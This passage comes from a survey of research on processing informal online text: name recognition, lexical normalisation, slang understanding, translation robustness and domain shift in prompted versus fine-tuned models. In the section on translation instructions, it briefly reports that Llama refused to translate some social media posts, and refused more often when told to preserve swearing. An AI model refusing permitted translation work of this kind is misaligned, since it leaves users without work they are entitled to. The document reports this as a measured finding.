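The scores also cover different kinds of detail, because Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each system only on the kinds it fully supports. spaCy's score covers people and locations. Qwen's also covers phone numbers, dates of birth and street addresses, and Qwen found almost all of these. Across all the messy messages, spaCy found 95% of people's names and Qwen found 78%. Each system found just under half of the locations. Qwen made fewer false finds overall, but someone mainly concerned with people's names would miss fewer with spaCy.

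Qwen missed many locations because it marked the city as part of the street address instead of separately. Other failures were more serious. It marked nothing in a message that began "lmao yeah so Daniel Singh was like", although the message contained a name and an email address. For 14 of the 560 messy messages, its output was too malformed for a program to read.

Two features of the test probably make the results look better than they would be in practice. The test counted any overlap with the right answer as a find, but a company that removes only half of an address still exposes the other half. Zafar and Nowaczyk also suggest that distinctive capitals help explain why spaCy did so well at finding people's names, and many of the messy messages they quote keep those capitals, as in "Daniel Singh". The tools could therefore rank differently on messages entirely in lower case.

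### How lexical normalisation works

Lexical normalisation also needs a decision about every word, but the answer is a replacement instead of a label. *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021* (Samuel and Straka, 2021) describes the strongest fine-tuned system in a 2021 contest. The system uses ByT5, a language model that reads text as bytes. It puts markers around each word in a post in turn, and ByT5 writes the marked word's standard form. Handling words one at a time is slow, but it keeps every replacement linked to the original word, even when one word becomes two.

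Samuel and Straka trained a separate model for each dataset in two stages. The first stage used clean Wikipedia sentences that they had damaged in ways seen in the labelled posts. In English, for example, they changed "people" to "ppl" 39.7% of the time. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on real posts with corrections. Reading bytes instead of ordinary tokens helped a great deal. When they skipped the first stage, ByT5, which reads bytes, removed 59.2% of the errors on average, against 33.6% for mT5, a similar model that reads tokens.

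These percentages are error reduction rates, which compare a system with a program that does nothing:

error reduction rate = (system's accuracy − do-nothing accuracy) / (1 − do-nothing accuracy)

Suppose 100 words in a text of 1,000 need changing. Leaving the text unchanged gives an accuracy of 90%. A system that corrects 70 of the 100 but introduces 10 new errors gets 960 words right, or 96%. Its error reduction rate is (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.60, usually reported as 60. A perfect system scores 100, and one that introduces more errors than it corrects scores below zero.

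### A prompted model behind a trained detector

Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiLexNorm++*, extended the contest's twelve datasets with five more, in Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. In their first trials, language models did poorly at normalisation when simply prompted, so they built a pipeline with three steps. Here is how it might handle the invented message "idk if hes comin tmrw":

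1. A detector, which is a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled posts, marks the words that need changing: "idk", "hes", "comin" and "tmrw".
2. A dictionary compiled from the same posts replaces words that the annotators nearly always changed in the same way, such as "tmrw" to "tomorrow". It leaves words with several likely replacements alone.
3. A prompted model deals with what is left, such as "comin". It sees the marked word in its sentence, along with eight randomly chosen demonstrations.

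The detector keeps the language model from changing words that are already fine. It also cut the amount of text the model had to process by 95%.

With GPT-4o in the third step, the pipeline reached an average error reduction rate of 53.53 over the 17 datasets. ÚFAL, the fine-tuned system, reached 53.59. Behind this tie are large differences between languages:

| Dataset | Most common replacement only | GPT-4o, no dictionary | GPT-4o, full pipeline | ÚFAL |
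|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.9 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| German | 32.0 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 25.6 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 42.2 |
| Vietnamese | 75.6 | 72.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| Thai | 41.9 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Korean | 6.4 | −12.2 | −8.7 | −2.4 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.3 | 49.1 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The pipeline with GPT-4o scored higher on six datasets and ÚFAL on eleven. Their average scores tie only because of Thai, where GPT-4o led by 37 points. Without Thai, ÚFAL would average 56.5 and GPT-4o 54.1. ÚFAL does poorly on Thai largely because it processes text as bytes, and each Thai character takes up about three bytes. When Buaphet and colleagues converted the Thai text to Latin letters, ÚFAL's score rose from 6.9 to 35.4.

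Buaphet and colleagues trained ÚFAL without its artificially damaged sentences because such errors are hard to imitate in the new languages. On the twelve older datasets, this version averaged 60.2 and GPT-4o's pipeline 58.6. The original ÚFAL, trained with the artificial errors and some additional labelled posts, averaged 66.2 in 2021. Where such data exists, the fine-tuned model is probably still clearly better than a pipeline with GPT-4o, though newer prompted models might close the gap.

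Prompting contributed less to the tie than the average suggests. Without the dictionary, GPT-4o fell to 49.1, and the three open models tested fell to between 32 and 42. Buaphet and colleagues describe these in one place as the scores of language models without any additional components, and in another as the scores without the dictionary. If the detector was still running, the models would have scored even lower on their own. The full pipeline needs labelled posts for all three of its steps, so it still requires annotated data.

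In English, always using the most common replacement from the training data scored six points higher than GPT-4o without the dictionary. GPT-4o can surely interpret common abbreviations, but without the dictionary it has no record of which ones the annotators chose to expand. In German, however, adding the dictionary lowered GPT-4o's score by more than nine points, so the dictionary's fixed replacements must often have been wrong for the sentence.

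Most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong replacement. If the pipeline had correctly replaced every word that the detector marked, its average would have been 85.6. The detector's mistakes account for about 14 of the points lost, and the later steps for 32. GPT-4o had the most difficulty with misspellings and with foreign words written in the local script. In Korean, every language model made more words wrong than it corrected.

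### What normalisation gains and what it erases

Normalisation is useful mainly if it makes a later task easier. The organisers of the 2021 contest tested whether it helps parsers, programs that work out the grammatical relations between words. They trained the parsers on formal text and ran them on seven collections of social media posts. On average, the parsers got 62.5% of the relations right on the original posts and 64.2% after normalisation by the best version of ÚFAL. Normalising with the simple list of common replacements gave half of that gain.

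Removing two thirds of the spelling differences improved accuracy only slightly on average, perhaps because many of them hadn't confused the parsers. Accuracy rose by five points on one English collection but fell by nearly one point on another, the tweets that Jiang and colleagues later annotated for names.

Buaphet and colleagues list earlier studies in which normalisation also helped with name recognition, sentiment and translation. Much of that work dates from before prompting became common, and it often aimed to make posts more like the formal text a model had been trained on. The training data of large language models already includes plenty of informal text, so normalisation probably helps them less. The spellchecker that recovered less than one point on damaged French questions supports this, although those errors were artificial.

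Normalisation can also change what a post conveys. In a Japanese example from Buaphet and colleagues, the writer calls something "omoroi", a casual word for funny. The normalised version, "omoshiroi desu", is standard but also polite, which changes the tone. GPT-4o made errors with politeness too, because a casual word can have more than one acceptable standard form. In Korean, it had trouble with emotional nuance and hateful words, which a sentiment or moderation system needs. Such a system can avoid losing this information by keeping the original post alongside the normalised one.

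## How well do prompted models understand and translate slang?

Strong prompted models can define much established slang and often work out an unfamiliar word from the sentence around it, but they can define few of the words that came into use near the end of the period their training data covers. In tests published in 2024, a prompted model translated Reddit posts better than purpose-built systems did. The quality of slang translation is harder to measure, because translators disagree about how much of the informality to keep.

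### Correct spelling, unfamiliar meaning

Models recover a misspelled word mainly from its form, but the form helps little with "tea" meaning gossip, because the spelling is already correct. A model has to know the second meaning and judge from the context which meaning applies. Some slang is so new that the training text contains little or nothing about it, and some is meant to keep outsiders from understanding.

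*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) examines chat messages about cybercrime. With enough context, language models sometimes understood "pulling m3th0d", where digits replace letters. But when someone asked "How much djs left?", a model thought "djs" had something to do with discounts, when the writer meant David Jones, an Australian department store.

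Prompted models define established slang much better when given a little context. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked models to define queer slang, much of which is ordinary words such as "bear" and "drag". Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly defined 70% of a sample of 50 terms and Llama 4 Scout 64%. In many of the errors, the model gave the word's everyday meaning. When the prompt said that the term was queer slang and included an example sentence, the figures rose to 100% and 90%. With this context, both models also correctly defined "lesbotorium", which neither could define from the term alone.

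This test was probably easier than reading real posts. The sentences came from Urban Dictionary, where people write examples to illustrate a term, and Claude appeared to have seen many of them in training. The word was also labeled as slang in the prompt, and real posts don't have such labels.

Finding a few slang uses of a word among thousands of ordinary ones is a harder test. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin. A simple word list would have flagged all of them, but only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged five other tweets, all of which the human annotator had marked as unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but wrongly flagged 45.

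The models sometimes correctly flagged tweets that the annotator had missed. In another set of tweets, all four models tested flagged a tweet mentioning "actavis" that the annotator had marked as unrelated. The company Actavis once made a cough syrup containing codeine.

Such large models are expensive to run on a whole platform's text. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) considered only small open models for its analysis of about 100 million Reddit utterances, and added a clean-up step to reduce false positives.

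Producing slang is harder than recognising it. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) removed Australian and Indian slang from example sentences and asked seven models with at most 8 billion parameters to fill the gap. The models produced the exact expression only 2–4% of the time, but picked it from four options 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the wrong answers kept the general tone but used an expression that wasn't regional. A model can understand "far out" and still write "wow" in its place, so the 2–4% score is a poor measure of comprehension.

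### Words newer than the training data

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, dated 4,271 new Korean words and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The models had to define a word, either alone or with one sentence that used it, or choose the word that fitted a gap from four options. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

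| Task | 13 commercial models, before cutoff | After cutoff | 8 open models, before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define it with one sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose it from four options | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |

Adding one sentence roughly tripled the commercial models' score on words from after the cutoff, but they still failed to define more than two thirds of those words. The multiple-choice scores are much higher because a model can often rule out the wrong options even when it can't define the right one exactly.

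Words from shortly before the cutoff were difficult too. Kim and colleagues followed five models over time and found that each could define only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Presumably people go on using and explaining a new word for years, so a model trained soon after the word appears has seen few examples. Web search narrowed the gap between older and newer words but didn't close it.

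Colloquial words were the hardest. Without an example sentence, the commercial models correctly defined 27% of them, compared with 37% of institutional terms. Most institutional terms combine whole nouns that reveal the meaning, while half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations. "Gapbunssa", for example, means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. Seeing a word in a sentence helped most when its form gave few clues to its meaning, adding 20 points or more for colloquial words and 13 for institutional ones.

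The scores are low in part because Kim and colleagues gave no credit for partly correct definitions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit in *KoNeoBench*, which tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2020 and 2024. GPT-5.4 scored 7.5 out of 10 without an example sentence and 8.7 with one. Models again did worse on newer words, but the decline was smaller when they were given an example sentence. Words that reach the news are probably easier than those that stay within an online community.

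Carpenter and colleagues simulated new English slang by replacing each slang term with the name of a Pokémon in 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated tweets containing the same terms. Before the change, the four models classified 90–100% of the tweets correctly. Afterwards, they found an average of 59% of the opioid tweets, though 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Only the slang term had changed, so the models must have relied on recognising it in many of the tweets they now missed. Finding some of the tweets may still be enough for someone monitoring drug use to notice a new term and add it to a search.

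### Messages meant for insiders

Okatsu and colleagues chose 100 messages that looked difficult from Discord, a chat platform, out of 1.28 million collected in 2023. Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant. They first saw only the message, then the 20 messages before and after it, and finally the channel's full history. At the last stage they could also search the web and consult a language model. Two open models from 2025 received the message alone or with the same 40 surrounding messages. Other students judged how many interpretations matched a reference:

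| Interpreter | Message only | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average of three) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | not tested |

With the same information, the models did far better than the students. But the students were outsiders working in Japanese on mostly English slang, while the models had learned from a great deal of English text. The result therefore does not show that the models understand slang better than members of the community would.

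The students' final score is hard to compare with the others because their individual answers were likely to match the reference interpretations. The same three students had agreed on those interpretations after discussing their answers, and an expert then reviewed them. Still, the jump from 5 to 63 suggests that the students had mostly lacked knowledge from outside the immediate conversation. The models had neither the full history nor a search tool, so the study can't show how much these would have helped them.

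Models often misinterpreted coded expressions that also made sense literally. One model read a code phrase for child sexual abuse material as a remark about food. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the interpretation is fluent and plausible. Nobody could interpret some messages, such as "Lemme google rw", where neither the conversation nor outside sources showed what "rw" stood for.

Fine-tuning a small model on slang doesn't necessarily make up for missing knowledge. The 2025 study *How do Language Models Generate Slang* compared a prompted GPT-4o with versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on examples of slang. GPT-4o did better on all three tasks, and fine-tuning improved Llama's results little or not at all on two of them. GPT-4o is probably much larger, so the comparison is better evidence about the limits of a small model than about fine-tuning in general.

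### How translation became robust to typos

Translation allows a closer comparison between prompted models and systems built for one task. After an influential 2018 experiment, researchers widely believed that neural translation systems were very sensitive to spelling errors. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) tested whether this was still true of newer systems.

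The study compared four kinds of system. The OPUS models are small translators, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB is a 3.3-billion-parameter translator for 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model with extra training in translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model. Tower and GPT-3.5 received their instructions in a prompt.

Peters and Martins damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of clean sentences by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the original sentence and a human translation. COMET always received the undamaged original. They then fitted a straight line to each system's scores:

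COMET with errors ≈ COMET on clean text + slope × share of words with an error

The slope is negative, and its size is the number of points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results from English to French:

| System | COMET on clean text | Slope, letters swapped | Letter deleted | Letter doubled | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
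| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the systems were within about a point of each other. When one word in ten has swapped letters, the fitted line predicts a loss of 7.1 points for OPUS and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. OPUS was the least robust system for all eight language directions and all four kinds of error. GPT-3.5 was nearly always the most robust, but its advantage was smaller in translation from Korean to English, where its slope for swapped letters was −20.9.

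None of the open systems was trained or designed specifically for robustness, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-3.5. Prompting can't fully explain the robustness, because NLLB doesn't use prompts and was about as robust as Tower. Size and the number of languages can't fully explain it either. M2M, a multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of similar size was almost as robust as the full one. Peters and Martins do not settle on a cause.

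### From typos to social media posts

To test slang as well as artificial typos, Peters and Martins also used MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations. They fine-tuned OPUS and NLLB, but not Tower or GPT-3.5, on other posts from the same collection.

| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| OPUS, fine-tuned on Reddit posts | 79.4 | 81.7 |
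| NLLB | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned on Reddit posts | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| Tower | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 84.7 |

Fine-tuning added 1.6 to 1.9 points, enough for NLLB to match Tower but not GPT-3.5. The test can't separate the effect of misspellings from the effect of Reddit's topics and slang. Only about 2% of the English words were misspelled, so spelling is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

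Correcting the spelling of the posts before translating them made the translations worse. Each of the two correctors tested lowered every system's score by at least a point, although they had raised OPUS's score by up to 40 points on heavily damaged sentences. One of the correctors improved 29% of Tower's translations from English to French and harmed 35%. Neither corrector had been trained on social media text.

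To isolate the effect of non-standard words, Peters and Martins translated tweets both as written and in a version normalised by hand. For English-to-German translation, estimated quality was lower on the original tweets than on the normalised ones by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

Later tests also favour language models. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared NLLB with three prompted language models on four collections of informal posts in English and French. Even without special instructions, a language model came first on every collection, Tower on three and Gemma 2 9B on the fourth. But on one collection, NLLB beat Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B by up to ten COMET points. Many posts in that collection begin with a list of usernames, which NLLB mostly copied and Gemma and Llama left out. Whether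 leaving them out is a mistake depends on what the translation is for.

### Three good translations of one sentence

Nishimwe and colleagues compared the rules that human translators had followed for the four collections. Translators corrected grammar in all four, but the rules differed on stretched words, unusual capitals, abbreviations and hashtags. The rules for RoCS-MT and PFSMB differed most, agreeing on only 5 of 12 features. RoCS-MT's translators standardised nearly everything, while PFSMB's kept most informal features, translating the French "mdr" ("dying of laughter") as "lol", for example. None of the four sets of rules includes an instruction to explain slang.

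Take a French post from PFSMB: "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila je te rendrez heureus". The writer is begging Thomas to leave Nabila, and "stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"). The third translation below is the one in the collection, and the other two follow the rules of RoCS-MT and of MMTC, another of the four:

| Rules | Translation |
|---|---|
| Standardise everything (RoCS-MT) | Thomas, please leave Nabila. I'll make you happy. |
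| Correct the spelling but keep unusual capitals and punctuation (MMTC) | Thomas please leave nabila I'll make you happy |
| Carry over informal spellings as well (PFSMB) | Thomas plizz leave nabila I'll make u happy |

The first translation would suit a reader who only needs to know what the post says. The third gives a better idea of how the writer sounds, and the second is a compromise. But a metric that compares translations with a single human version will give the highest score to whichever is closest to that version.

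Gemma misunderstood the post and began its translation with "Thomas stopped". When the prompt included PFSMB's rules, Gemma made the same mistake, but its COMET score rose from 63.0 to 68.3, so a higher score doesn't always mean the model understood more.

The score can also understate a real change in tone. Another writer complained of "un réveil casse couille", a vulgar phrase for an unpleasant awakening. Gemma wrote "a rough awakening" without instructions and "a shitty wake-up" with them. The second is much closer to the tone of the original, yet the score rose by only 0.3 points, less than the half point that Nishimwe and colleagues treat as meaningful.

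Across whole collections, Gemma generally scored higher when its instructions matched the human translators' rules. The gain was only 0.2 points on RoCS-MT, because Gemma already standardised most posts by default, but up to about nine points on MMTC, mostly because Gemma kept usernames. Tower largely did not follow the instructions. Llama refused to translate some posts, and its refusal rate rose to 8% on two collections when the instructions required it to preserve swearing.

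These findings make the earlier Reddit results harder to interpret. MTNT has no published rules for its translators, so fine-tuning on it may have taught OPUS and NLLB the translators' preferences as well as the language of Reddit. The test with normalised tweets has a related problem. It used COMET-Kiwi, which needs no human translation for comparison but, as Nishimwe and colleagues found, gives lower scores to very informal translations. A system that preserved a tweet's style could therefore look less robust than one that standardised it.

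### Training on social media still helped

A large language model can also improve with further training. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Machine Translation on Social Network Services with Large Language Models*, describe RedTrans, a system for translating between Chinese and English on the social network Xiaohongshu. They trained Qwen2.5 72B on 3.3 million general translation pairs and 600,000 pairs selected for social media. They then trained it on about 26,000 examples of human preferences between translations, including expert rewrites where neither option was good enough.

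They tested the result on 2,858 items from a social platform, including slang, memes and emoji. The scores average two measures of how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Score on social media text |
|---|---|
| RedTrans | 0.516 |
| GLM-4-Plus, prompted | 0.508 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted | 0.462 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.455 |

RedTrans scored 0.054 higher on social media text than the model it started from. Some of that gain must come from general translation practice, because RedTrans also improved by 0.015 to 0.039 on four test sets not designed for social media. The larger gain on social media suggests that the specialised data helped too, but Guo and colleagues didn't check this by training a version without that data.

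Measures based on matching words also work poorly for slang. Guo and colleagues give two correct Chinese translations of "You are not my type", one a plain statement and the other an idiom that literally means "you are not my dish". The two share few characters, so a model that has learned which one the platform's translators prefer will score higher without understanding the English any better. GLM-4-Plus came within 0.008 of RedTrans without this training.

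## Does in-context learning lose less than fine-tuning when the domain changes?

Large prompted models usually lose less accuracy than small fine-tuned models when their prompt or training examples come from a different domain than the input. They don't always end up more accurate, because the fine-tuned models often start well ahead. Their smaller losses seem to come more from size than from prompting, since fine-tuning has usually handled the change of domain about as well when researchers applied both methods to the same model. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, and the models in it are now several generations old.

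### Two baselines for a drop

Suppose a model is given labelled book reviews as examples, and scores 90 on other book reviews, 75 on airline reviews and 75 on video game reviews. Its score drops by 15 points in both new domains, but the effect of using book examples can differ between them. If it would have scored 80 on the airline reviews with airline examples and 70 on the game reviews with game examples, then using book reviews lowered its airline score by five points and raised its game score by five.

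Calderon and colleagues, whose numbers these are, separate the two cases with three scores. SS is the score when both the examples and the test come from the source domain, and TT is the score when both come from the target domain. ST is the score with examples from the source and a test from the target. The two drops are:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Subtracting one from the other gives:

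source drop − target drop = (SS − ST) − (TT − ST) = SS − TT

ST cancels out, so the difference between the two drops doesn't depend on how the model handles the change of domain. It reflects only how much harder the target domain is than the source domain, even for a model with the right examples.

| Target | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | SS − TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
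| Game reviews | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

A negative target drop means that examples from another domain worked better than examples from the target domain. Calderon and colleagues suggest how this could happen. A model that learns from elementary maths problems may be able to solve the few easy problems in a graduate-level set, while a model that learns from the graduate-level problems may learn nothing because they are too hard, and so fail on the easy ones too.

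If researchers test every pair of domains in both directions, each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so differences in difficulty cancel out and the average source drop equals the average target drop. Many studies instead test only moves to an especially hard dataset. Calderon and colleagues give an example with three domains. Over all six moves between them, the average drop is 2.5 points by either measure. Over the three moves to a harder domain, the average source drop is 15 points, but the average target drop is 1.7. A reader who saw only the source drops would wrongly conclude that the model breaks down outside its own domain.

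A practical disadvantage of the target drop is that computing it requires labelled examples from the target domain. Someone who had plenty of those could use them instead of the source examples.

### Fourteen thousand shifts

Calderon and colleagues tested 12 fine-tuned and nine prompted models on seven tasks, each with five or six domains. For sentiment, the domains were reviews of airlines and of five kinds of Amazon product. For summarisation, they were Reddit posts about drugs, fitness, politics, relationships and the video game League of Legends. The study covers more than 14,000 domain shifts, counting every combination of model, set-up and pair of domains.

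The fine-tuned models learned from 2,000 to 50,000 labelled examples of one domain, depending on the task. The prompted models received an instruction and four randomly chosen demonstrations from the source domain. To limit costs, Calderon and colleagues ran the prompted models on only three domains per task, with 200 inputs from each, and compared them with the best fine-tuned model on the same 600 inputs.

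These are the average scores of that fine-tuned model and GPT-4. The first four rows give F1, and the last three give a measure of how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference text. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, other domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
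| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Writing review titles | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

GPT-4 never lost more than the fine-tuned model when the domain changed, but the fine-tuned model started ahead on six of the seven tasks and stayed ahead on four of them.

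The largest drop was in aspect-based sentiment, which concerns opinions about particular features, such as a laptop's battery. The fine-tuned model lost 27 points and GPT-4 lost three. Fine-tuning had given the smaller model a 23-point lead in the domain it was trained on, but in the new domain the two models scored within 0.7 points of each other, a difference too small to be meaningful with 600 inputs. GPT-4's drop was small partly because it had not learned the task very well from four demonstrations.

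In question answering, neither model's score dropped noticeably, so fine-tuning kept its lead of about 12 points. The domains were Wikipedia articles on different subjects, which are probably similar in style. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 led by 0.9 points before the shift and 2.0 after it, so its smaller drop accounts for only about half of its final lead.

The scores for written text measure similarity to a reference rather than quality, like the translation scores discussed earlier. When Calderon and colleagues read some of the prompted models' output, they found it as good as the references or better. They had also kept only review titles that took at least three quarters of their words from the review. The fine-tuned model could learn from thousands of examples to reuse the review's words, which may explain part of its lead on titles.

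Like GPT-4, the open model Llama 2 70B did well when prompted. In Calderon and colleagues' results, it scored 93.9 in sentiment across domains, compared with 91.7 for the fine-tuned model, and it was also slightly ahead in aspect-based sentiment, with 48.6. These scores are exceptions to the paper's claim that the fine-tuned models beat every open prompted model both within and across domains.

### How much of the loss comes from harder domains

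A single change of domain can cause a larger drop than the average. In aspect-based sentiment, the largest source drops were similar, at 28.9 points for GPT-4 and 35.3 for the fine-tuned model, but the largest target drops were 6.9 for GPT-4 and 32.4 for the fine-tuned model. At least 22 of GPT-4's 28.9 points therefore came from moving to a domain that was harder for it anyway. Examples from the wrong domain did serious damage to the fine-tuned model but much less to GPT-4.

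The domain of the demonstrations still matters for prompted models. If it had no effect, SS, TT and ST would be equally likely to come out in any order. Calderon and colleagues tested this for each task and found the orders too uneven to put down to chance in every case except question answering with prompted models, which narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance. On most tasks, fine-tuned models showed the ordinary pattern, a loss by both measures, in more than half of the shifts, while prompted models had a more even mix of losses and gains.

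Fine-tuned models tended to have a larger target drop when the two domains differed more in how often they used particular words, with correlations of 0.73 for sentiment and 0.54 for aspect-based sentiment. For prompted models, the same correlations were only 0.12 and 0.19. A company could therefore compare word frequencies to estimate how well a fine-tuned classifier will transfer, but this would be little help with a prompted one.

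ST was also much more closely related to TT than to SS for most tasks, so a model's score in the domain where it learned the task is a poor guide to its score in a new one, and labelling a small sample from the new domain is a better guide.

Real shifts are probably more damaging than the ones in this study. Calderon and colleagues varied the topic but kept the labelling rules and the share of each label the same across domains. In one further experiment, they let the share of unanswerable questions vary between 5% and 40% rather than fixing it at 20%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa-large's average drop stayed below half a point, but its largest target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points. Online communities can easily differ this much in how often a label applies. For instance, complaints make up a larger share of messages to an airline than of posts on a travel forum.

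### Anchoring to the source domain

Calderon and colleagues attribute the smaller performance drops of prompted models to what they call weaker anchoring to the source domain. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit source examples, so the model may rely on patterns that hold only in that domain. A model prompted with four demonstrations still draws mostly on its original training to do the task.

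If this is right, adding demonstrations should strengthen the anchoring. In the experiments, more demonstrations usually improved scores in both the source and the target domain, but sometimes the source improved more, which widened the drop slightly. Suppose four demonstrations give a score of 70 in the source domain and 68 in the target, and sixteen give 76 and 72. The drop grows from two points to four, but the model scores four points higher in the target domain. Calderon and colleagues recommend using more demonstrations, from the target domain if possible.

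A single demonstration was a partial exception. It often made GPT-3.5 less accurate than no demonstrations, possibly because the model copied the demonstration's label.

More training data doesn't always increase anchoring. Fine-tuning on more source examples raised scores in both domains. On classification tasks, it left the average drop unchanged and tended to reduce the worst drops. The drops grew only on some writing tasks, including Reddit summaries and review titles.

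Calderon and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with its token embeddings frozen. These are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and freezing them was meant to stop training from adapting them to one domain's vocabulary. In sentiment analysis, this raised the cross-domain score by half a point and cut the largest target drop from 19.2 to 13.0, without lowering the source-domain score. In natural language inference, it made little difference.

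### Fifteen unfamiliar question sets and a stack of hard cases

An earlier study found that prompted models were more robust in question answering. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models. All but the zero-shot models learned from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers tested the models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, which included questions about Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, news stories and medical articles.

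Awadalla and colleagues accounted for the fact that a model with a low SQuAD score has few points to lose on other datasets. They fitted a trend relating the fully fine-tuned models' SQuAD scores to their average scores on the other datasets, then measured how far each model was above or below it. If fine-tuned models that score 75 on SQuAD typically score 60 elsewhere, a prompted model that scores 75 and 65 is five points more robust than expected.

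Prompted models were well above the trend, with or without demonstrations. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted model with demonstrations by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Fine-tuning's lead disappeared when the domain changed, as it did in aspect-based sentiment.

Prompting didn't have an advantage in every domain. On new questions about Wikipedia, no model lost much, so there was little room for one method to do better. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, two of the larger prompted models were more robust than fine-tuned models, but most prompted models were not.

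Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned large GPT-style models on 16 to 1,024 examples. More examples raised the SQuAD score but made the models less robust relative to the trend, which fits the idea of anchoring. However, methods that change only a small fraction of a model's weights were no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, so the share of weights changed can't be the whole explanation.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, reached a similar conclusion with BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks. Fine-tuned models did better in the source domain when they had enough labelled data, while large prompted models, including LLaMA and GPT-3.5, did better outside it.

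But the choice of datasets gave the prompted models an advantage. Yuan and colleagues wanted the shifts to be hard, so they fine-tuned a model on each source dataset, tested it on the candidate datasets and favoured those where its score fell the most. For sentiment, they trained T5-large on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9. They left out IMDb film reviews, on which it scored 92.7, and included tweets, on which it scored 49.9. They used no prompted model in this selection. The benchmark therefore consists largely of datasets on which fine-tuning was already known to fail, and a different kind of model is likely to look better on them even if it is no more robust in general.

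### The objection about model size

The models compared so far differ in size as well as in method. The largest fine-tuned model in the study by Calderon and colleagues had 737 million parameters, while Llama 2 70B had almost a hundred times as many. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to earlier work, including the question-answering study, where it says the largest fine-tuned model had 1.5 billion parameters. Another study compared GPT-3 with a version of RoBERTa 500 times smaller. In such cases, nobody can tell whether the prompted model is more robust because of prompting or because of its size.

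Mosbach and colleagues compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same models, using seven sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, either as demonstrations for in-context learning or as training data for fine-tuning, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

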